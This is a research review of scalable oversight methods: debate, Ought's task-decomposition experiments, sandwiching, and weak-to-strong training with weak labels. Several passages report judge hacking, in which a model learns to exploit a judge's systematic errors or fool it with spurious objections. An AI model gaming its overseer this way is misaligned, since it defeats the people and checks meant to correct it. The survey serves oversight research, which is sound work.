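# What mixed and negative experimental results imply for scalable oversight

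## What scalable oversight is and how it is tested today

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a supervisor, which may be a person or a weaker AI system, judge or train an AI system on tasks the supervisor cannot reliably evaluate alone. It is part of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The research agenda is based on the expectation that these methods will keep working as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

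Suppose a person with no medical training asks a language model what to do about a pain that won't go away. The model offers two answers, the person picks the one that sounds better, and the developer trains the next version on many such choices. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works well as long as raters can tell good answers from bad ones. The person in this example can't reliably do that, so training rewards whatever sounds like good medical advice, whether or not it is.

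*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of the same problem on a larger scale, in which an assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code and no human can tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Developers now train AI systems for autonomous software engineering and new mathematical research. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) starts from the observation that even an expert would find it very difficult to judge the full output of such a system directly.

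Researchers have tested possible remedies since 2018, with mixed results. Some methods recover part of the lost performance, and debate between AI systems helps in some settings but not in others. Researchers have scaled back their studies of splitting tasks into parts. Do these results count against the agenda, or only against the experimental stand-ins for superhuman AI? Which further results should lead optimists and pessimists to revise their views?

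### The main proposals

Decomposition, also called factored cognition, means splitting a hard task into parts small enough for limited workers to do or check. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a scheme called Iterated Amplification for tasks such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which one person can neither do nor understand well enough to judge someone else's work. The scheme starts with a human expert and an untrained model. The expert breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the expert combines the subanswers. The model then learns to predict what this team would answer. At first the copies are useless, so the model learns only what the expert could answer unaided. After that, the copies can help the expert answer slightly harder questions,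 the model trains on those answers, and the process repeats. The scheme assumes that several copies working together can do better than one copy alone, which depends on the structure of hard questions as much as on AI.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game between two AI systems. Each system answers the same question, and they then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations and doesn't need one, because each side has a reason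 to raise the objection that hurts the other most. This depends on the paper's explicit claim, which it calls empirical, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debate is primarily a way to train models, and a trained model can answer without an opponent. In a later variant, one system proposes an answer and the other criticises it.

Weak-to-strong training does not improve the supervisor. The experimenter fine-tunes a strong model (trains it further) on labels from a weaker one and measures how far the student surpasses its teacher. The student won't necessarily do so, because it is trained to copy the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code probably already has some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions, in which case the weak labels need only draw out what it knows. They distinguish this approach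 from methods that improve the supervision itself. Still, it pairs a weak supervisor with a strong system, as debate does, and the results bear on the same question.

### Why every experiment uses a proxy

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) said that scalable oversight could not be tested directly because no system then broadly exceeded human abilities. Progress since then has weakened that reason, but a second problem remains even with better models. To find out whether a supervisor judged correctly, the experimenter needs the correct answer, and nobody has it for the tasks where oversight matters most. A machine can check the answers to some tasks, such as competition mathematics or code with tests, but developers hardly need an overseer for those. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and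 colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics but kept the true answers out of debate training, because a developer who had such labels would just train on them.

Researchers build a proxy, a present-day stand-in for humans overseeing superhuman AI. They pick a task with known answers, put the supervisor at an artificial disadvantage, and set the answers aside for scoring. The general scheme is called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues turned into an experimental design. The model sits between non-experts, who lack some skill or knowledge the task requires, and experts, who have it. The non-experts work with the model using the oversight method being tested, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts only score the outcome at the end. In the medical case, the test is whether non-clinicians can get a language model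 to give only appropriate advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

If the experts find mistakes, the researchers revise the method and repeat the experiment. But the aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because an overseer of superhuman AI would have no experts to check the results. How often researchers looked at the correct answers while developing a method therefore matters, since a real overseer won't have that help. Burns and colleagues report that they checked against the correct answers many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks until late.

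Bowman and colleagues also relaxed the scheme from the start. They used multiple-choice questions with a fixed key in place of experts, and their participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, went further and let language models play the non-experts, which is cheaper and faster. What is left after both changes is a weak judge, a strong helper and an answer key. (The judge, in all these experiments, is the person or model whose verdict decides a debate or serves as the training reward.)

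### Four ways to weaken the supervisor

The simplest way to put the judge at a disadvantage is the hidden-text setting, in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. The usual material is QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories of some 5,000 words. The debaters quote from the story, and in the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues a tool verified that each quotation came from it. The judge clearly lacks information here, and experimenters can measure how much that matters by giving the judge the story. But the judge lacks only access to the text, and could answer the question after half an hour's reading. This makes the setting a poor model of overseeing a superhuman system, which, as Kenton and colleagues point out, would presumably also surpass people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge.

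Non-experts come closer, but the size of the gap depends on who is recruited. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks. On each task, one person beat the model unaided, scoring 84% against 57% for the others on exam questions and 89% against 49% on timed reading. The researchers dropped both people from the results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote questions on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. They balanced their human judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Before any debate, the judges answered about 48% of the specific two-choice questions correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

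A smaller model makes a convenient judge, and experimenters can repeat the test with any pair of models. But a smaller model is not always worse at the task. Carro and colleagues chose debaters that outrank the judges on standard benchmarks, yet judge models without an artificially induced belief answered almost 80% of the same questions correctly on their own, which left much less room for debate to improve their accuracy. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about 67% of the held-out mathematics problems itself. The supposedly stronger model started slightly below that level and overtook the judge only after some training.

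Researchers can also restrict a judge's reasoning. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, and held its visible response to fewer than fifty words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems independently and had to rely on what the debaters said. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) used a related handicap, giving a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge. Such handicaps are easy to adjust, but it is much less clear whether a model cut off from its own reasoning fails in the way a human judging more capable debaters would.

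### Baselines, and the share of the gap recovered

A judge's accuracy after a debate, such as 75 per cent, needs to be compared with the same judge's accuracy without the debate. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the options but gets no help. In the hidden-text setting, direct answering without the text gives a natural floor, and direct answering with the text gives a natural ceiling. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer both before and after the debate instead of using a separate baseline group.

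The other common baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed and the judge may ask it questions. Experimenters usually assign the answer, so that the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which human feedback cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and they concede that it is probably a weak baseline. Sudhir and colleagues argue that beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. A result in which debate beats consultancy but not direct answering is therefore modest evidence for debate.

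In *open* consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. This is closer to how people use AI systems, but the score then depends heavily on how truthful today's models are. Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical protocol in which the judge believes whatever the model says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model they tried chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would have scored above 90% without providing any oversight.

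To express how much a method achieves between a floor and a ceiling, researchers use the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the method reaches 70%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A method that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that adds nothing scores 0. The score is negative if the method makes performance worse than the floor, so a result of 55% would give −0.25.

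How informative a PGR is depends on its floor and ceiling, which differ between studies. For Burns and colleagues, the floor is the weak teacher's own performance and the ceiling is the strong model's performance when trained on true answers. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the floor is 72.6%, the best accuracy a model reached when it trained against the judge with no opponent, and the ceiling is 77.3%, from training on the true answers. Debate reached 74.7%, which is about two percentage points above the floor and gives a PGR of about 45%. With a gap this small, a one-point error in debate's accuracy changes the PGR by about 20 percentage points. The 45% is not comparable to the "about half" that Burns and colleagues report between a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4.

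### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Most debate experiments measure the judge's accuracy, meaning how often the verdict is right. They usually test this at inference time, prompting models to follow the protocol without training them on the outcome. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that this is a proxy for what they want to know, since the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to debaters whose training has converged. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examine what they call a narrower prerequisite, which is whether debate on verifiable tasks gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of correctness than consultancy or the bare answer does.

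Judge accuracy can mislead even as a prerequisite, as the gullible judge shows. Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the AI's incentive to be honest instead. Their agent score difference is the log-probability that the judge gives the true answer when the AI argues for it, minus the log-probability that the judge gives the false answer when the AI argues for that. If a judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive value means the AI scores higher by being honest. The gullible judge gets zero because it believes both equally.

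A developer who trains a model with debate will care more about the accuracy of the trained model's answers than about the judge's accuracy. The second doesn't reliably predict the first, because a noisy judge can still improve a model over many examples, and a judge that starts out accurate can have blind spots that the model learns to exploit. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues measured how often the model's final answer matched the reference, but not whether its reasoning was sound.

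The judge may also become less reliable during training. A model under training pressure may find the judge's systematic errors and win approval by exploiting them instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. Accuracy is a poor way to detect this, because if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is 90% accurate but has caught no mistakes. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds of correct verdict and both kinds of error. It is 1 when every verdict matches the truth and 0 when the verdicts carry no information about it. They treat a fall in this coefficient during training as the sign that the model is exploiting the judge. The coefficient need not move with the model's own accuracy. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and co-workers in which the answers became more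 accurate while the critic was learning to fool the judge with spurious objections.

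## Experiments on breaking tasks into parts

Between 2018 and the end of 2019, a non-profit called Ought tested task decomposition on people, because language models were still too weak to take part. It wanted to find out whether a team of limited workers can do better than its members can alone, as Iterated Amplification assumes. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, had founded Ought. Its funders were Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano, who co-invented Iterated Amplification.

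By July 2018, Ought had built two software prototypes, including Mosaic, which became the web app for its experiments (Ought, 2018). In its end-of-year update, Ought described the pieces of work it had in mind as small and "mostly context-free", so that people could supervise them without knowing the big picture (Ought, 2018).

In an early relay experiment, the first participant worked for a few minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, and left notes in a shared document. The next participant had the same amount of time to read the notes and continue. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and critic of the approach, later passed on one participant's account that people spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth said this second-hand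 account basically matched Ought's own write-up.

In these early experiments, participants produced answers. Someone who had to list the nouns in a sentence would split the job, hand out the parts and assemble the results. In March 2019 Ought switched to having participants check answers, which it called factored evaluation, and the noun task became a choice between two proposed answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. First, any interesting task had grown into an enormous tree of subtasks. Second, checking is often easier than doing, as with a Sudoku. Third, if an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers and somebody can evaluate them, there is little point in rebuilding that ability out of small pieces. Fourth, a learning system that can't copy a demonstration exactly needs to be told which of two imperfect answers is better.

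The new experiments were a recursive version of the hidden-text setting. For example, two experts would read an album review from the music site Pitchfork and tell a judge what the critic thought of the album. One expert answered honestly, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong answer. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review, and could ask up to six questions before choosing. Neither expert could misquote the text. Each question started a new round of the same game, in which a different judge decided which expert's reply was honest and could ask further questions. The game ended only if the judges in the lowest rounds chose without asking any.

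Ought could not show that judges reliably found the honest answer, even though more than 60 participants together put in over 150 hours a week. In one tree of questions, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without anyone choosing an answer to the original question. Ought responded by letting the two experts agree on a single path to explore.

Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win. They did find some tactics, but many of these relied on quirks of the game or of album reviews, and Ought's staff also struggled to come up with good strategies. The staff concluded that a few people would have to focus on developing strategies, ideally with a background in probability and logic. These results are evidence about the resources and skill required, but because an unfinished tree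 has no verdict to score, Ought learned little about whether a patient, well-trained group would have got the answers right.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought then narrowed the task. Judges no longer asked questions. Experts wrote a short argument in advance, and participants judged its steps separately. Ought (2020) reported the results in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, its last technical report on these experiments.

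The arguments concerned film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert who worked for Ought read a review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, and a second expert picked quotations from the review to rebut the argument.

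Every claim came in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw the bare claim. At depth 1, they saw it with quotations for and against. At depth 2, they saw it with several supporting subclaims, each with its own quotations. The depth-2 arguments averaged about four steps, while the shorter versions had one.

Each participant saw a single step, without the review, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the quotations, or how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people rated each step. Ought chose a percentile and a threshold, and a step failed if that percentile of its ratings was below the threshold. For example, if four people rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails if the threshold is 50%. If any step failed, Ought rejected the whole argument.

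Without arguments, participants had to guess whether each claim was true or false, and they got 20 out of 51 right. The table shows how much the arguments helped. For each depth, Ought used the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The last row leaves out two claims that had too few ratings.

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
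|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A rule that rejected every claim would be about 51% accurate, so 69% is a modest gain. It is probably also an overestimate, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. At depth 2, the best percentile was the 1st. With seven or eight ratings per step, this is close to taking the lowest rating, so one sceptical rater could get an argument rejected. When Ought used the median rating with a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

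The results depended so heavily on the settings because participants disagreed a lot about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read. Most average ratings were above 50%, even for claims that the experts had written to be false. The method did catch some bad arguments. When each step was scored by its 25th-percentile rating, nine of the 25 false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the 24 true claims. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) called the method "brittle in its current form", even for arguments of one to five steps.

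More ratings would help if these errors were random slips, but many were not. Ought looked closely at nine false claims that had passed under one of its settings, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. However, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert had no way to point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation states that something is missing. (Researchers working on debate have run into a related problem with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can locate.)

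Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations included the words "rich kids" and "brats", which the reviewer used to describe immature adults. Clues to their real age were scattered through a review of up to 5,000 characters, and no short quotation would have established it.

Ought proposed letting experts rebut arguments in their own words, which would probably help with the Chinese film. Scattered evidence is a harder problem for decomposition, because the meaning lies in the whole passage and each judge sees only a fragment. Ought expected larger trees to help but didn't test this. Some failures had nothing to do with decomposition. In eight of the 12 cases where the method rejected a true claim, mistakes by the experts who built the argument contributed substantially.

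The most important question for scalable oversight is whether deeper arguments make limited judges more accurate. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 changed the totals by only a claim or two, and Ought said its results didn't show whether the two depths differed significantly. Some depth-2 judges also had more text to read. The experts had chosen claims that suited depth-2 arguments, so even a clear improvement might not have carried over to other claims.

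### Why Ought stopped

At the end of the report, Ought looked forward to experiments with trees of depth five and questions about whole collections of books, but it never published them. In a comment under Evans's post, Wei Dai asked whether this was the final update and what it implied for alignment schemes of this kind, and got no answer there.

Ought ended its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. The team came to think that good forecasts depend mostly on good research and reasoning, so it turned Elicit into an assistant for finding and summarising academic papers. Elicit is now an independent company with $9 million in venture funding, according to Ought's *Updates*.

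In a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Stuhlmüller came closest to explaining the change. He wrote that during the early experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. The team had to decide whether people should reason about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether decomposition had failed or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed to depend on details of the task and were unlikely to hold in real use. A product would supply tasks that somebody needed done and faster feedback, and the team also liked building things.

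An Ought co-founder had earlier described Elicit as a continuation of the experiments, with language models in place of the participants. Elicit splits a research question into subquestions, finds papers on each, answers each subquestion from the abstracts, and combines the answers.

So Ought stopped without having refuted decomposition. A refutation would require trained participants, a suitable task, trees that finish, and accuracy that fails to improve as the trees grow. Ought's trees were slow in 2019, and its 2020 comparison of two shallow depths was too noisy to be conclusive. Its record still gives some reason for pessimism, because after nearly two years of work the method was unreliable even on a one-page film review that any participant could have read in a few minutes.

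How much the failures count also depends on what Ought was trying to show. A comment under *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, an essay on an alignment forum, is almost certainly by Rohin Shah, because the commenter was drafting an entry for the Alignment Newsletter, which Shah wrote. He said that Ought had looked for experiments that would support a safety case if they succeeded, not ones that would rule out factored cognition if they failed. This was why Ought talked about very hard targets, such as getting people with little time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Shah didn't expect a small group to manage that without extra tools, and he thought Ought didn't either.

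If he is right, the failures are weaker evidence about decomposition than they seem. But a team that only runs such experiments never gets a result that would justify giving up.

### The case against problem factorization

Wentworth argued in 2022 that Ought's difficulties had been predictable. He called his post a one-sided rant and not his considered view, but its argument is serious. Companies and bureaucracies already divide thinking among many people and have strong financial reasons to do it well. In his experience they do it badly, even though most of their members are honestly trying to help. Coordination is scarce, and it's hard to define a piece of work so that someone without the context can do it properly.

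Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows how to write one. He expects them to produce a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. He accepts that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. But he argues that an alignment strategy based on decomposition would have to split almost every problem it is applied to, and that a single subproblem that people can't divide without losing something crucial could ruin the result.

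Shah replied that a tree of AI copies would have less office politics than a company, because the copies would all pursue the same task. Developers could also work out an elaborate protocol once and use it for every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. And the tree could become far larger than any organisation, since 100 rounds of Iterated Amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2^100 members if each copy can ask two subquestions. Wei Dai added that economists' explanations of inefficiency in firms depend on people having different interests, which copies of one person would not have.

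Wentworth was not persuaded about goals or size. He had worked at startups where about 20 people broadly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems, and bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also worried that because members of a very large tree have to choose which messages to pass on, an urgent or persuasive message can spread up the tree whether or not it is true, even if everyone means well. He accepted Shah's argument about protocols, but said that if the approach depends on them, researchers should make testing them on people a high priority.

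The relay experiment is weaker evidence for Wentworth than it first appears. Shah had predicted that it would fail because explaining half-finished work to someone else takes so long, and he said he would have been much more hopeful if each person had had 30 minutes. Ought's trouble with strategies also fits Shah's point about protocols. Concentrated work on a protocol is hard to justify for one experiment with 60 participants, but much easier for a developer who can reuse the protocol across millions of model calls.

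Wentworth's point about generality is harder to answer. Another participant in the discussion described hardware projects in which the best fix for a laser problem was to change the algorithm, and nobody would have noticed that fix without understanding both the laser and the algorithm. Ought's move from producing answers to checking them helps somewhat, because a checker only has to find the flaw. But the claim about high-school activists was false for reasons that no single judge could see.

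### Decomposition by language models

Language models can do the pieces of work quickly and cheaply, which removes the most obvious obstacle Ought faced. Some experiments with them have clearly succeeded, although in many of these the researchers already knew how to split the task. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 work out nested arithmetic expressions one operation at a time. With one level of nesting, the model was right 66% of the time, compared with 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, it was right 17% of the time, compared with under 2%. The rules of arithmetic determine the steps here, and accuracy still dropped quickly because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. In the original experiments on Iterated Amplification, Christiano and colleagues also used algorithmic puzzles, and a program supplied the subquestions.

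Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried a less artificial task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise entire books. A simple program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left. Human raters could compare each summary with the short text it was based on, so they could supervise the training without reading the book, which is what decomposition promises for oversight. The quality was mixed, however. As with Ebert's reviews, the parts were easier to capture than the whole, and many of the best model's summaries read more like lists of events than coherent accounts. That model matched human-written summaries for only about 5% of books.

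In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues at Ought had human developers refine how a task was split. The developers traced each wrong answer to the step that caused it, then divided that step further or gave it more context. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%. This shows that developers don't have to know the right decomposition at the start. But they could see where the system was going wrong only because they had the correct answers.

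*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most extreme example. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system called the model repeatedly until one option led by enough votes, and it finished the puzzle without a mistake. Ought had wanted to combine judgments in a similar way, but voting can't help much when most judges overlook the same missing evidence. Errors on a single Hanoi move are easier to outvote. The researchers also gave the model a strategy for the puzzle, so it didn't have to devise one.

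Models can choose how to split a task themselves, although early attempts went poorly. In 2019 Ought used GPT-2 to break factual questions into parts, look up each part on Google and combine the results. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Ought also trained the model on estimation questions, such as how many cells are in an adult frog, which a person might answer by dividing the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched the human ones only 15% of the time, and it needed highly structured data to learn the task.

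Newer models are much better at breaking tasks into parts. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long text in a programming environment and let the model write code to search it, divide it and call copies of itself on the pieces. The system could handle inputs around 100 times longer than the model could read at once, without being told where to divide them. People therefore don't always need to know in advance how to break up a task. But these tests mostly involved finding or combining information in long documents, which are fairly easy to divide, and the researchers already had the answers. The tests also measured how well the system performed, not whether a weaker overseer could tell when a model had split a problem in a way that left out something important. Ought included a malicious expert in its games to test for this problem.

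## Training strong models on weak labels

Weak-to-strong training relies on a strong model learning well from labels that are often wrong. It changes neither the task nor the supervisor, whereas decomposition makes a hard task simple enough for the supervisor to handle. Many later studies build on December 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who used models from the GPT-4 family as both teachers and students.

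Each experiment had three steps. The researchers first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then fine-tuned a larger model on the small model's labels. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its performance set the ceiling for calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR). Pretraining the largest model had taken about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

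The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, each converted into a choice between two answers. In the chess task, the model had to name the best first move in a puzzle. The remaining task was reward modelling. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which response a human rater would prefer, and its scores then replace the rater's during the assistant's training. Burns and colleagues used the data behind ChatGPT's reward models and measured how often the student picked the preferred response, but did not use the student to train an assistant.

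| Task family | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What the most successful remedy did |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | Teaching through models of intermediate size helped, especially for large students |
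| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points |

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting. For a given teacher, the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with student size on the language tasks but fell on chess. The chess trend is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise superhuman systems this way.

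For chess, the team therefore added intermediate models to reduce the gap between each teacher and its student. The small model's labels were used to train a somewhat larger model, whose labels were used to train the next, and so on up to the largest. This helped a good deal in chess, but preliminary tests found only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

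With unlimited data, a student trained to match its teacher's labels should learn to copy the teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. The students in these experiments avoided this partly because they trained briefly on limited data. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it finished one pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

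Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and teacher gave the same answer. With plain training, their rate of agreement was often higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be repeating the teacher's mistakes on at least 10% of the examples. Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had the capacity to learn them.

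Ordinary training penalises the student whenever its prediction differs from the teacher's label. The confidence term, which the paper calls an auxiliary confidence loss, offsets this by reinforcing the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. It greatly reduced the copying of the teacher's mistakes, and on many of the language datasets the student recovered nearly all of the gap. It slightly harmed small students, presumably because their own predictions were less reliable. The term would also entrench any mistake that a strong model already makes with confidence, so it helps only where the student's predictions are better than the teacher's.

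Reward modelling is the task closest to what a developer would need, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Copying errors in the weak labels seems to explain only a little of it, because stopping training at the best moment raised the PGR by only about five percentage points. Their other experiment suggests that the concept itself was hard to elicit. They first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without data on which responses people had preferred, and then trained it on the weak labels. This raised the PGR even when the ceiling model got the same extra training, and combined with stopping at the best moment, it brought the PGR to about 30–40%.

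They explain this by salience, meaning how prominent a concept already is in the model's internal representations. A language model probably has a very salient concept of whether a film review is positive, but a vaguer one of which of two chatbot answers a paid rater will prefer. The explanation is plausible, but some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the extra text may also have leaked some knowledge of what a good answer looks like.

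### Two ways the setup may flatter the method

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and the problem they care about, and both could make the results too optimistic.

The student models in the 2023 experiments had learned from text that people wrote, not from the outputs of small language models, so they had little practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. A future system will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If human supervisors label its training data, it may most easily learn to give the answers a human would give, including the wrong ones. Larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less, but this may not hold when the teachers are human.

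The second difference is that the pretraining data may already have contained the answers. Simple science questions like those in one of the test datasets almost certainly appear on the internet, along with their solutions. On many tasks, showing the largest models five correctly labelled examples in a prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them. Nobody will have written down superhuman knowledge, so it may be much harder to draw out of a model.

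The team ran one experiment to address this. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a far stronger vision model that had learned from images alone, without category labels. The stronger model performed much better than AlexNet, so label leakage can't be the whole explanation, though people can still recognise the categories used.

### What the strong model already knows

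*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers complementary knowledge as an explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy might learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. The teacher and student are right about different questions, so the teacher's labels can correct some of the student's mistakes without erasing what it already knows. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove something similar for a simple two-layer network. Under their assumptions, the strong model learns the teacher's task efficiently and keeps its other abilities. But they assume that pretraining has already organised the relevant knowledge, which is in doubt for superhuman tasks, and they tested the theory only on synthetic data.

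If the model already has the knowledge, a developer might not need a teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. On a task where people reached about 60% accuracy, the method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. This result is encouraging for the leakage problem because the method drew out an ability that the human annotators lacked.

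The method also couldn't discover an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favors mentioning the sun. Weak labels have an advantage here because they carry some information about what the supervisor wants.

However, that information can be ambiguous. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another feature is more salient than truth. One dataset contained true and false public statements that leaned left or right politically. Even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. In another test, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and a character in the prompt endorsed one at random. These endorsements also made the methods less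 accurate.

Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which 99% or all of the computer commands were safe, as they might be when a developer is looking for rare attacks. Other training sets mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method was reliable on any of these, including training on easy questions with correct labels in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. Combining methods helped only partly.

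These experiments make the imitation problem more concrete, although they didn't use weak teachers. Suppose human supervisors are right about most examples and share a false belief about the rest. Their labels then fit "what people believe" better than "what is true", so we shouldn't expect a student trained on them to learn to predict the truth unless it is the more salient of the two.

### Unfamiliar data

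In the 2023 experiments, the teacher learned its task from the same kind of data that it later labelled. A human supervisor may have to label data unlike what they learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its teacher, so the PGR was negative.

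Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each one. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without information about which one that was, and it beat the best alternative by 55% in image classification, 57% in text classification and 33% in preference alignment. But RAVEN begins by training on examples where all the teachers agree, which it treats as easy, so it would also treat an example as easy if all of a developer's human supervisors made the same mistake on it. In the main experiments, the teachers differed only in their random starting points.

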